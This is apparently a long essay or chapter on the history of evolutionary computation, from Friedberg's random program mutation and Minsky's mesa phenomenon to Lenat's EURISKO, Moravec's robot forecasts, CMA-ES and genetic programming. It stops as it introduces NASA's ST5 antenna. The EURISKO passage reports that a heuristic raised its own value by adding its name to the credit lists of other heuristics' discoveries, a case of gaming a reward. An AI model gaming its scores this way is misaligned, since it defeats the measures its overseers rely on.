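A population tests many variants at once, so a larger one can evolve faster. Suppose a mutation with a one per cent advantage occurs once in 100 million births. In a population of a million it arises every 100 generations, and since only one in 50 copies survives and spreads, the average wait for a successful copy is 5,000 generations. In a population of 100 million the average wait is only 50 generations, while the time the mutation takes to spread through the population rises only from 2,760 generations to 3,680.

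In nature this is a gain in speed, because the animals all live at the same time. But both populations average five billion births before the mutation succeeds, so a computer that simulates each life does the same amount of work either way, although many processors can share it.

A second reply is that evolution can change how useful its own mutations are. Lenski's bacteria are a small example, since the preparatory mutation made a later innovation more likely. Sex is a larger example, at least where MacKay's assumptions roughly hold. Animal development also makes mutations more useful. When a mutation lengthens a limb, muscles, nerves and blood vessels usually grow to fit without a separate mutation for each. A calculation that assumes mutations never become more useful can therefore underestimate what evolution achieves later on.

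However, selection cannot favour a mutation for what it will make possible thousands of generations later. The preparatory mutation in the bacteria had to persist by chance or because it had some other benefit. In an evolutionary algorithm, the programmer can supply a good encoding from the start, which requires some understanding of the problem, or let the encoding evolve, which takes more generations.

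## Random mutation of programs from 1958 to 1980, and why it failed

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg used an IBM 704 computer in Poughkeepsie, New York, to test whether a machine could learn to program itself by trial and error. According to the Harvard Crimson, he reasoned that for a machine to translate a language or practise a profession, people had to either reduce these activities to an exact science and spell out every step, or build a machine that didn't need the steps spelled out. He tried the second approach on tasks that a programmer could have coded in a minute.

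### Friedberg's 64 instructions

Friedberg simulated a very simple computer, named Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". The learner filled 64 numbered locations with random instructions. Herman ran the program, and the teacher checked whether the right answer had appeared in the right place. *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, 1958) describes the principle as trying many programs and choosing for each location the instruction most often associated with success. A success therefore counted in favour of every instruction in the program, each in its own location.

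One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which means storing a one if both bits are ones and a zero otherwise. Herman learned some tasks of this kind, but Marvin Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would. Herman would have finished far sooner by replacing each failed program with 64 new random instructions than by trying to build on its experience.

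Howard Campaigne (1959), in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning*, reported that Friedberg's machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success. He then considered a slightly harder task that combined two unrelated jobs. If one program in 300,000 does the first job and one in 300,000 does the second, about one in 90 billion does both. Campaigne estimated that the combined task would take perhaps a million computer hours, or 114 years on one machine.

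Campaigne looked for a way to shorten the search. His programs had 16 lines and used only four kinds of instruction, and their usual task was to copy a word from one memory cell to another. He counted the task as learned after 100 successes in a row. There were 2^96 possible programs, and he estimated that about one in 4,000 worked. He compared three ways of changing a program after a failure:

| Change after each failure | Approximate trials or errors before success |
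|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole program at random | 2,500 |
| Rewrite one instruction, taking each in turn | 6,000 |
| Rewrite one instruction, chosen by its record of successes | more than 100,000 |

Of the methods compared, the one that learned nothing from its failures performed best and the one closest to Friedberg's performed worst. Another result also suggests that the methods succeeded through luck. When Campaigne put the word in two cells instead of one, so that more programs would succeed, the median number of trials fell from 5,800 to 2,600.

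These were only partial tests of evolution. Campaigne's program changed after every failure, whether or not the new version was any closer to working, so there was mutation but no selection among the failures. He saw this limitation and suggested a form of recombination, in which each new trial would combine lines from two successful programs. He hoped that a double task would then take the sum of the trials needed for its parts, not their product. With the figures above, that would be 600,000 trials instead of 90 billion.

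### The mesa phenomenon

Minsky wrote that in hard problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills with steep sides, and blamed it for part of the failure. Hill climbing works by following small improvements, so where small changes make no difference, it has nothing to guide it.

A four-line program shows the effect. It uses three of Campaigne's kinds of instruction. LOAD copies a word from a cell into the accumulator, the computer's working register. STORE copies the accumulator into a cell, and COMPLEMENT swaps the accumulator's ones and zeros. The task is to copy the word in cell A to cell B. With four cells, each line can hold any of nine instructions, so there are eight ways to alter it. If the cells hold unrelated words and the accumulator starts at zero, the 32 possible changes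 have these effects:

| Line | Instruction | Changes with no effect on the result | Changes that ruin it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LOAD A | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | STORE B | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | LOAD C | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | STORE D | 7 | 1 |

No single change makes the program only slightly worse. If a mutation turns line 1 into LOAD C, for example, cell B receives the wrong word and the program fails every trial. It is then one change away from perfect, but it scores the same as a program that does nothing. Only one of its 32 possible changes repairs it, and the other 31 leave its score the same, so the scores can't guide the search toward the repair.

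Sewall Wright had worried about false peaks. Minsky also thought they were troublesome, but he thought the greater trouble in really difficult problems was finding any significant peak at all.

Minsky also argued that Friedberg's learner should have given credit for a working program to groups of instructions that do a job together, not to single instructions. In the example, STORE B is useful only when LOAD A comes before it. If the learner scores each line separately, it marks STORE B down for every program that loaded the wrong word first.

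Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in the second part of *A Learning Machine*, had been more hopeful. After several changes to the learner, they compared machines that graded individual instructions with machines that didn't, and concluded that grading can help. According to Minsky, the improved system was still slightly worse than chance, even when the experimenters started it off with some useful instructions. He suspected that the improvements worked only by making the search take larger steps, which brought it closer to picking programs at random. Both claims can be true, since grading may improve the learner and still leave it worse than chance. But Minsky's comparison matters more, because gradual improvement is worth the trouble only if it beats chance.

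Friedberg and colleagues had one clear success, which came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty. Minsky noted that this experiment did not use the grading mechanism. He concluded that a learning machine needs a graded series of problems, each solvable by simple combinations of methods it already has. Otherwise it must start with much more ability, or go through "fantastic exploratory processes" of a kind perhaps found only in the history of life. He thought that even evolution must have developed special mechanisms early on to keep together the genes that solve one part of a problem.

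### Evolving machines that predict

Lawrence Fogel set out to evolve predictors instead, because he thought that intelligent behaviour depends on predicting one's surroundings. He began work on what he called evolutionary programming in 1960 and studied it at General Dynamics in San Diego, according to *Lawrence J. Fogel* in the Engineering and Technology History Wiki. Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described the experiments in their 1966 book *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*.

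Their candidates were finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states. When a symbol arrives, the machine looks up that symbol and its current state in a table, which gives the symbol to output and the next state. The output is a guess at the next symbol in the sequence. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, distinguishes the early form of the method from later genetic programming by this choice of candidate.

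Fogel and his colleagues used five kinds of mutation:

- change an output symbol
- change the state that follows
- add a state
- delete a state
- change the starting state

Each parent machine produced a mutated offspring. The program scored parents and offspring by how well they would have predicted the symbols seen so far, and kept the better half. From time to time, the best machine predicted a symbol it had not yet seen. The program then added the true symbol to the record and continued the evolution.

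This design avoids much of the mesa problem. Every altered table is still a working machine, and changing one entry affects only the guesses that use it. Because each machine is scored on hundreds of guesses, it can also be slightly better or worse than its parent, which Friedberg's all-or-nothing tasks did not allow.

In one experiment the sequence recorded whether each successive whole number was prime. A machine earned a point for each correct prediction and lost a small amount for each of its states, which was meant to keep machines simple. The best machine had four states at the 200th symbol but only one at the 202nd, and from then on it always predicted "not prime". When the run stopped after 719 symbols, 81.9% of the predictions had been correct.

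That result is less impressive than it sounds. Only 128 of the first 719 numbers are prime, so always guessing "not prime" is right 82.2% of the time. The population had learned only that primes are uncommon. The scoring also made it hard to learn more, because the first step towards a better understanding of primes lowered the score. A machine that correctly rejected every even number above two, but called every odd number prime, would have been right only 67% of the time.

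Fogel and his colleagues then raised the reward for predicting the rarer symbol correctly. Between about the 150th and the 547th number, the evolved machines predicted a prime 132 times and were right 65 times. A machine that rejects multiples of two and three and accepts every other number from 152 to 547 would get exactly the same totals. So evolution did find some structure once the fitness function rewarded it.

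However, mutation could never have produced a full solution, because the experimenters had chosen to represent programs as finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, so one that predicted every symbol correctly would eventually have to repeat itself, and the primes never settle into a repeating pattern.

### Lenat's case for plausible changes

In *The Heuristics of Nature* (1980), Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, described random mutation as a method that artificial intelligence researchers had tried and abandoned. Early researchers had hoped to produce programs by making random changes and keeping the ones that worked. This "generate and test" approach failed because useful changes are so rare that the generator almost never produces anything worth testing, and speeding up the test does not help much.

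Lenat's remedy, "Plausible-Generate and Test", puts knowledge into the generator, which uses heuristics to propose changes. Heuristics are rules of thumb that usually help but can be wrong, so the method keeps the test to catch mistakes.

Random changes repair the broken copying program once in 32 tries on average, but a programmer who sees that cell B has received the wrong word will suspect the LOAD in line 1, which leaves three other cells to try. Turing had expected the same kind of gain from an intelligent experimenter. Lenat wanted the program to supply this expertise, but someone first had to write the heuristics down.

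### AM, EURISKO and Lenat's own hand

Lenat already had a program that worked this way. AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis, explored elementary mathematics. He gave it 115 basic concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics for creating new concepts and judging which were interesting. One heuristic was to relax a definition that hardly anything satisfied. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led AM from numbers and their divisors to numbers with very few divisors, the primes. AM also arrived at Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

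*AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna, 1984) found that the written account of AM did not match the program well enough to show how it had reached its results, and that some of the heuristics seemed tailored to particular discoveries. Lenat also watched the runs, named concepts he recognised, and could steer AM towards those that interested him. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the mathematics AM found and how much Lenat put in or picked out.

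Lenat and John Seely Brown offered another explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and small changes to such programs often happen to produce meaningful mathematics. In their example, two lists are defined as equal if their first items are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. If AM removes the comparison of first items, the remaining definition tests whether the lists have the same length, which is a step from lists to numbers.

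A single deletion here produces an important idea, whereas in Friedberg's machine code it would most likely have had no effect or broken the program. Lisp suited mathematics so well that even fairly simple changes had a good chance of making sense. As AM moved further from its starting concepts, the definitions grew longer and useful changes became rarer. The heuristics could not sustain AM's progress because Lenat had written them for sets and lists, not the new concepts.

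Lenat built EURISKO to overcome this by letting the program improve its own heuristics. He broke each heuristic into small parts, so that changing one part would usually leave a rule that still made sense. EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat won the American championship in 1981 with a fleet of many small, heavily armoured ships that he had designed with EURISKO, and he won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

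EURISKO ran overnight, and in the morning Lenat reviewed the results, discarded the poor ones and steered the program in better directions. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and EURISKO with 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. EURISKO is therefore weak evidence that a program can guide its own evolution, though it is good evidence that evolution can work with a skilled human guide.

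EURISKO also ran into the problem of assigning credit. It gave heuristics a higher value for contributing to good discoveries. One heuristic that arose during a run gained a high value by adding its own name to the list of contributors to other heuristics' discoveries, and Lenat had to intervene.

### Lenat's hypothesis about DNA

Lenat extended his argument to living things. He suggested that evolution may have begun with random mutation, but that over billions of years DNA could have accumulated heuristics about which mutations are worth trying. One such heuristic might make a gene more likely to mutate if its recent mutations had been successful. If he was right, the search that produced human intelligence was no longer blind, so human evolution is not evidence that blind search can produce a mind.

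This was a conjecture by analogy with computer programs, and biologists have not adopted it. The standard view is that mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed them to a virus. If exposure had caused the mutations that made bacteria resistant, each culture would have had roughly the same number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none and some had very many. This is the pattern one would expect if the mutations had arisen by chance before exposure, since bacteria that mutated early would have left many resistant descendants.

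Biologists accept that some parts of a genome mutate more often than others. In some bacteria, for example, genes that affect the outer surface contain stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often, which helps the bacteria evade a host's immune system. Selection may well have favoured this arrangement, but it only raises the mutation rate where mutations have often helped in the past. The bacterium still cannot pick out the particular mutation it needs.

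## Moravec's proposal to rebuild animal minds in the order they evolved

Hans Moravec's proposal avoids the trouble with random mutation because engineers make the changes. He worked on robots that steer by camera, first as a doctoral student at Stanford and from 1980 at Carnegie Mellon. He developed the proposal in papers from 1976 to 2003.

### Evolved minds as proof that the design is within reach

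In his 1976 essay, Moravec pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, a small water animal with a simple net of nerves. Yet he described a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, pulled out the cork. Crows and ravens solve problems with forebrain regions that mammals lack. Moravec concluded that intelligence may be easier to construct than people assume. However, octopuses, birds and mammals all descend from an animal that already had nerve cells, so they are evidence only about the steps after nerve cells evolved.

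In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an earlier version of the essay, Moravec (1976) explained how nature or an engineer could find such a complex design. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so searching through whole designs soon becomes hopeless. Designing small subassemblies and then combining them takes much less work. The search effort then grows exponentially with the size of each stage but only in proportion to the number of stages, although planning the stages adds effort that grows exponentially with their number.

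Suppose a machine has 30 parts, with ten options for each. A search through whole designs would have to cover 10^30 designs. Splitting the search into ten stages of three parts each leaves 1,000 designs per stage, or 10,000 in all. If the planning work doubles with each added stage, it adds the equivalent of checking 2^10, or 1,024, more designs. Smaller stages are not always better, since with 30 stages of one part each, the planning alone would equal checking about a billion designs.

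Building a machine in stages saves work only if the builder can tell a good subassembly from a bad one before the whole machine exists. Friedberg's learner could not do this, because half of a correct program scored no better than a useless one. An animal's ancestry provides a series of intermediate designs known to be good, since every ancestor worked well enough to survive and breed.

This is why Moravec thought engineers could match whatever had evolved. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms, so even a staged search might need more resources than engineers have. The inference also depends on Earth not having been exceptionally lucky, which is hard to check because planets where intelligence did not evolve have no observers.

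Moravec compared AI to flight before the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but early machines such as Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for their weight. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the wings afterwards. He wanted AI researchers to get much faster computers and then improve crude programs by experiment. The analogy supports his case for more computing power but not for following evolution's order, because aircraft builders did not work their way through insects and bats before attempting something like a bird.

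John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory and Moravec's adviser, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one image as fully as human vision does in a tenth of a second. McCarthy suggested that if the machine lacked only speed, Moravec could run it for two days and show that it saw as well as a person. He noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

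This is a strong objection to the idea that only speed was missing. But slow machines also slow down research. Moravec often needed hours of computing to find out whether a change to his program had helped, and he could not reasonably try ideas that would have taken days or weeks.

### A faster process on the same path

Moravec expected a "much faster process" of cultural and technological evolution to replace evolution by DNA, random mutation and natural selection. He thought the two were essentially the same kind of search, because people also try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines of work. People search faster because they can exchange ideas and predict the results of simple trials, much as Turing's experimenter could choose a promising change.

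Moravec doubted the speed of blind evolution but not the path it had taken. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious. He thought conventional AI had imitated some rational thought, but that this was only about a millionth of the problem. He expected the fastest progress from robotics, which would add abilities to machines a few at a time, in roughly the order that animals had gained them. Engineers could look to animals for answers along the way.

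Moravec started with seeing and moving because computers were worst at them. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for moving ordinary chess pieces. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals had competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people were not very good at it and machines could catch up easily.

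In 2000 Moravec added that this path needs no great theories, since natural intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms. His robots would also have to be viable, which meant finding buyers. He reported that customers rejected robots that got stuck in a corner or fell down stairs after a month of perfect work, but would forgive one mistake in six months. But a robot can be a useful step towards a better one and still not sell, which can break the chain. This happened with the robots of several small companies founded in the 1980s.

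### Four generations of robots

Moravec planned four generations of "universal robots", machines that could do many kinds of physical work. He rated their computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He revised the speeds and dates several times, most fully in *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003).

| Generation | Main new ability | Decade given in 1991 | MIPS given in 2000 | MIPS given in 2003 | Date given in 2003 |
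|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | follows a program for almost any simple chore | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | 10,000 | by 2020 |
| Mouse | learns from success and failure | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | 300,000 | about 2033 |
| Monkey | rehearses in a simulated world | 2020–2030 | 5 million | 10 million | about 2043 |
| Human | reasons abstractly | 2030–2040 | 100 million | 300 million | about 2053 |

If Moravec's lizard-like robot bangs its elbow while chopping beef, it will keep banging it until somebody changes the program. His mouse-like robot has alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the other hand, and each alternative has a number showing how desirable it is. Programs for "pain" and "pleasure" lower or raise these numbers, so after enough knocks the robot changes hands. This resembles the machine Turing trained on paper in 1948, and Moravec also expected such teaching to be tedious.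 His monkey-like robot would therefore practise in a simulation of the kitchen before it touched any food.

The last step departs from evolution's order. Moravec expected conventional AI researchers to develop reasoning programs separately, and engineers to connect them to a robot with a good simulator. The simulator would link the programs' symbols to real objects, such as a knife on a worktop.

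Moravec based the even spacing of the generations on the steady growth of computer power, but the animals had evolved at uneven intervals. In the preface to his next book, which he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he wrote that it took 300 million years to get from tiny insect-like ancestors to something like a lizard. Reaching the mouse stage took another 150 million years, the monkey stage 70 million and the human stage 50 million. At ten million times the speed, those intervals become 30, 15, 7 and 5 years. Counting from 1998, the lizard-like robot would arrive in 2028 and the human-like one in 2055. Moravec acknowledged that his timetable was probably too bold in the short run, but he thought it was too timid in the long run.

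### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

The speeds for all four generations depend on an estimate for the human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based it on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million places in an image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina is therefore worth

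100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

The multiplication by size is the weakest step. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, which would put the brain at 1 to 10 million MIPS. This implies that Moravec's figure is too large, although Sandberg concluded that it might be too small. He also made a separate estimate of 10 billion MIPS, based on the number of signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex.

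Moravec defended volume as a better measure than cell count because evolution can make two small nerve cells as easily as one large one. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate for the brain rose from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. The last increase came because he switched from cell counts to volume.

The estimates in the 1998 discussion range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a factor of 10,000. If computer power doubled every year, as Moravec reported for the 1990s, this difference would shift the date by about 13 years. If it doubled every two years, the shift would be about 27 years.

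Moravec used computer chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Other chess programs needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency. If the brain's capacity is instead 10 billion MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency was about one in 3,000, and we can't tell from the match which estimate is right.

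### Where the ten million comes from

Moravec got the figure of ten million by comparing the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems with the number of bits in the memory of large computers.

| Neurons or bits | Nervous systems | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| a few hundred | worm-like animals, 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| about 100,000 | earliest vertebrates, 470 million years ago | 1955 |
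| a few million | amphibians, 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| 100 million or more | small mammals, 220 million years ago | 1985 |
| several billion | early primates, under 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| tens of billions | early apes, 30 million years ago | 2000 |
| about 100 billion | humans, today | 2005 (forecast) |

Nervous systems took 570 million years to grow as much as computer memory did in 65 years, a ratio of 8.8 million. Between neighbouring rows, the ratio varies from about 6 million to 16 million. Ten million is therefore a fair round number for the ratio, and Moravec summed it up as a decade of computer growth for every hundred million years of evolution.

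He acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary, but said a different match would leave the slope unchanged. This is true if both sizes grow at steady rates, but the match determines which animal a computer resembles. In his 1998 paper, Moravec had put the brain's memory at 100 trillion connections of one byte each, or 8,000 bits per neuron. A computer with 20 billion bits counts as an early ape at one bit per neuron but as an amphibian at 8,000. Moravec compared the robot computers of 2000 to guppies based on their speed, about 1,000 MIPS.

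A larger memory doesn't by itself make a brain or a computer more intelligent. Moravec puts an elephant's brain at about five times the size of a human one, and a computer with an empty memory can do nothing. The comparison shows that industry enlarged computer memories far faster than evolution enlarged brains, but not how fast engineers were finding the programs to put in them. Moravec told Hanson that information technology had moved so fast because hundreds of thousands of people had contributed.

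In 2003 Moravec reached the same figure by comparing robots' progress with animal evolution. Animals had taken about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, robots would match the remaining 350 million years of evolution in 35 years, by 2038. Yet in the same article he expected human-like robots only "within 50 years".

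Moravec's calculation assumes that evolutionary time is a rough measure of engineering difficulty, but his earlier examples contradict this. He had compared the light-seeking "tortoises" that William Grey Walter built around 1950 to bacteria, and the computer-controlled robots of about 1970 to the first animals with nervous systems. The timeline in his 1976 essay has cells appearing about 3.6 billion years ago, so robots covered some three billion years of evolution in 20 years, about 150 million times as fast as evolution did. McCarthy had already noticed the problem in 1976, when he remarked that most of evolutionary time apparently passed at the lower levels, perhaps even before sex evolved.

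### How many trials engineers would need

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if computer power set the pace of AI, funders could dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100-MIPS computers, and computing power per dollar doubles every year. Their computers become powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and give each a computer that costs 100 times as much, this happens in year 14. But Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time.

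Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include the number of trials and the cost of each. If adding workers never made them less productive, the best plan would be to stop research, wait for cheap hardware and then hire millions of people.

Moravec wrote that natural intelligence had taken no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including the failures, but he did not show how he got this figure. If 300,000 engineers each tested one idea a day for fifty years, they would run about 5.5 billion trials, so each trial would have to be worth nearly 200 million survival experiments to match that total. Moravec's argument that a feasible amount of trial and error is enough therefore depends on how much engineers gain by choosing their trials, sharing the results and copying biological solutions.

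Hanson also questioned whether faster computers explained the progress Moravec saw. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition had improved with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on computer speed. They preferred problems where progress seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained. Moravec answered that most human know-how is unconscious and needs both great speed and a vast store of knowledge, which robots would have to build up in stages. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormously powerful computers, but maintained that computer power was determining the rate of progress at the time.

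### Evolving a robot's eyesight

By 2000, Moravec's laboratory had begun to automate some of its design search with a program that tuned the settings of its three-dimensional mapping software. The program projected the original photographs onto each trial map. In a good map, a spot on a wall receives the same colour from every photograph, so the program looked for settings that made the colours agree.

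In *The Simulated Evolution of Robot Perception*, a doctoral thesis that Moravec supervised, Martin (2001) went further and evolved the vision program itself. The robot had to avoid obstacles in office corridors with a single camera. Each candidate program received an image and had to find the lowest non-floor point in a given column, which indicates the distance to the nearest obstacle. Its fitness depended on how close it came to the answers a person had marked.

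In the first experiments, Martin gave evolution great freedom in how to scan the image. After 51 generations of 10,000 programs, the best was only slightly better than one that ignored the image and always answered "the bottom". Martin then added a poor hand-written program to the starting population, and evolution cut its error by a factor of 5.8, to an average of 2.4 pixels per column.

The successful programs all scanned vertically, so Martin removed horizontal scanning and simplified the scanning instruction. Evolution could then produce good programs without a hand-written program to start from. A run with 4,000 candidates and 50 generations took just over a day on a two-processor computer. In both cases evolution succeeded only after a person had narrowed the search, which is closer to Turing's guided process than to blind evolution.

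Martin wrote the steering program by hand and tested the best evolved vision program on the robot. In five runs along one corridor, the robot travelled between 21 and 260 metres before a collision, which was roughly as good as published hand-written systems. In another building, it mistook a stripe of red carpet for an obstacle every time, because the camera showed the stripe as black. Martin recommended the method to researchers looking for new ways to build robots that see, but he thought writing the program by hand was probably easier for anyone who just wanted a working robot quickly.

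## Evolutionary computation since the 1970s: what it solves and where it stops

Martin's vision program came from genetic programming, one of several evolutionary methods that researchers developed after the early failures. Minsky thought those failures happened partly because a small change to a program seldom makes it slightly better or worse. Much of the later progress came from encodings and scores that avoid this problem.

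### Evolution strategies and the size of a mutation

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began evolving engineering designs as students in Berlin in the 1960s, using a method they called the evolution strategy. Each design was a list of measurements, such as the angles of a jointed plate in a wind tunnel, and a mutation added a small random number to each measurement. Changing all the angles slightly changes the plate's performance only slightly, so measured performance can guide the search.

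The hard part is choosing the size of the mutations. Tiny ones help about half the time but gain almost nothing, while large ones nearly always overshoot. Rechenberg calculated the best size for two simple landscapes. At that size, about 27% of mutations helped on one landscape and 18% on the other. He therefore proposed, as a rule of thumb, making mutations larger when more than one in five succeeds and smaller when fewer do.

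Even at the best size, the search slows down as the number of measurements grows. On a round bowl-shaped landscape with *n* dimensions, halving the distance to the bottom takes about 3.4*n* trials when *n* is large. That is 340 trials for 100 measurements and 3.4 million for a million. Gradient descent could reach the bottom of the same bowl in one step of the right length, because the steepest way down leads straight there.

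A single mutation size also works badly in a long, narrow valley. Suppose a design improves only when two lengths grow together. Independent random changes will often lengthen one and shorten the other. In the 1990s Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed a method that learns such combinations, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It draws each candidate from the formula

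candidate = *m* + *σ* × (random step with covariance *C*)

Here *m* is the current best guess, *σ* is the overall step size, and the matrix *C* records which measurements should change together. *Investigation of Algorithms for Highly Nonlinear Model Fitting on Big Datasets* (2017) breaks the loop into four steps:

1. Draw a new population around *m*.
2. Keep the best candidates and move *m* to their weighted average.
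3. Adjust *σ*.
4. Update *C* so that steps in recently successful directions become more likely.

In the third step, the program adjusts *σ* based on the path that *m* has taken over several generations. If successive steps point the same way, fewer and larger steps would have covered the distance, so the program increases *σ*. If they cancel out, it decreases *σ*, as *A parallel implementation of the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (2018) explains. Both this method and the one-in-five rule rely on a theory of what good progress looks like. *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (Hansen, 2008) describes an alternative that needs no such theory but requires two extra evaluations.

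The mutations in CMA-ES are random, but past successes make some more likely than others. Lenat had imagined that DNA works in roughly this way. The method requires no understanding of the problem. Its matrix has *n*² entries for *n* measurements, which means 10,000 entries for 100 measurements and a trillion for a million, so the standard method suits small and medium-sized problems.

### Holland's building blocks

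In a 1975 book, John Holland of the University of Michigan set out a genetic algorithm with recombination at its centre. He used templates, which he called schemata, to explain why cutting and swapping strings should help. The template 11\*\*\*\*\*\*, for example, matches every eight-bit string that starts with two ones. Each eight-bit string matches 256 templates, so scoring one string gives a little information about all 256.

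Holland proved a lower limit on how fast a template spreads:

expected copies next time ≥ copies now × (*f*/*a*) × (1 − *c* × *d*/(*L* − 1) − *k* × *u*)

In this formula, *f* is the average score of the strings that match the template, and *a* is the average score of the whole population. Each string has length *L*. The template has *k* fixed positions, and *d* is the distance between the first and the last. The probability of recombination is *c*, and the probability of mutation per bit is *u*.

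In the starting population of the four-string example, only string B matches 11\*\*\*\*\*\*. It scores 6 against an average of 3, so selection doubles the template's expected number of copies. With *c* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.001, the lower limit is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.002), or about 1.8 copies. String B is also the only match for 1\*\*\*\*\*\*0, but a cut anywhere can separate the two ends, so the lower limit is only 0.6. Good short templates therefore tend to multiply. Holland expected recombination to assemble them into longer and better ones, an idea known as the building-block hypothesis.

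Critics pointed out that the formula predicts only the next generation and doesn't show that combining good blocks produces a good solution. In 1987 David Goldberg described "deceptive" problems, in which combining the best short blocks leads away from the best answer. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reviews the disagreement over how much this matters. Some researchers thought deception was overemphasised, while Darrell Whitley concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging.

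Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed a fitness landscape that they expected to suit the genetic algorithm. Each 64-bit string was divided into eight blocks and scored points only for blocks made up entirely of ones. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average to find the best string. A hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, needed about 6,200. When one string completed a block, its descendants took over the population and spread the zeros in its other blocks, so recombination had little variety left to combine.

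### Evolving programs, and pursuing several goals

John Koza's genetic programming, which he presented in a 1992 book, represents a program as a tree and recombines two programs by swapping branches. Suppose the target is the formula *x*² + *x*, and the parents are (*x* × *x*) + 3 and *x* − (*x* + 1). Swapping the 3 in the first parent with the first *x* in the second makes one offspring (*x* × *x*) + *x*, which matches the target.

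Every swap of this kind gives a formula the computer can evaluate, and the score can measure how wrong the formula is. At *x* = 0, 1 and 2, the first parent is off by 3, 2 and 1, while the second is off by 1, 3 and 7. Selection can therefore favour the first parent before any program is correct, which was impossible in Friedberg's all-or-nothing tasks. Koza's group used the method to design electronic circuits, some of which matched patented inventions. Evolved programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing useful, which makes them slower to run and harder to understand.

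Many engineering problems have conflicting goals. NSGA-II, an algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, compares candidates on each goal separately instead of combining the goals into one score. Take four bridge designs with these costs and weights: A (2, 9), B (4, 5), C (5, 6) and D (8, 2). B is cheaper and lighter than C, so C goes into a lower rank. A, B and D share the top rank because none of them is both cheaper and lighter than another. When the next generation doesn't have room for a whole rank, the algorithm prefers the designs that differ most from their neighbours. The user can then choose from a range of good compromises. Having several goals can also help a stuck search move forward, since a candidate that can't improve on one goal may still improve on another, though Lehman and Stanley note that this doesn't always help.

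### The antenna on NASA's ST5 mission

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, with an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who evolved the antenna, say it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

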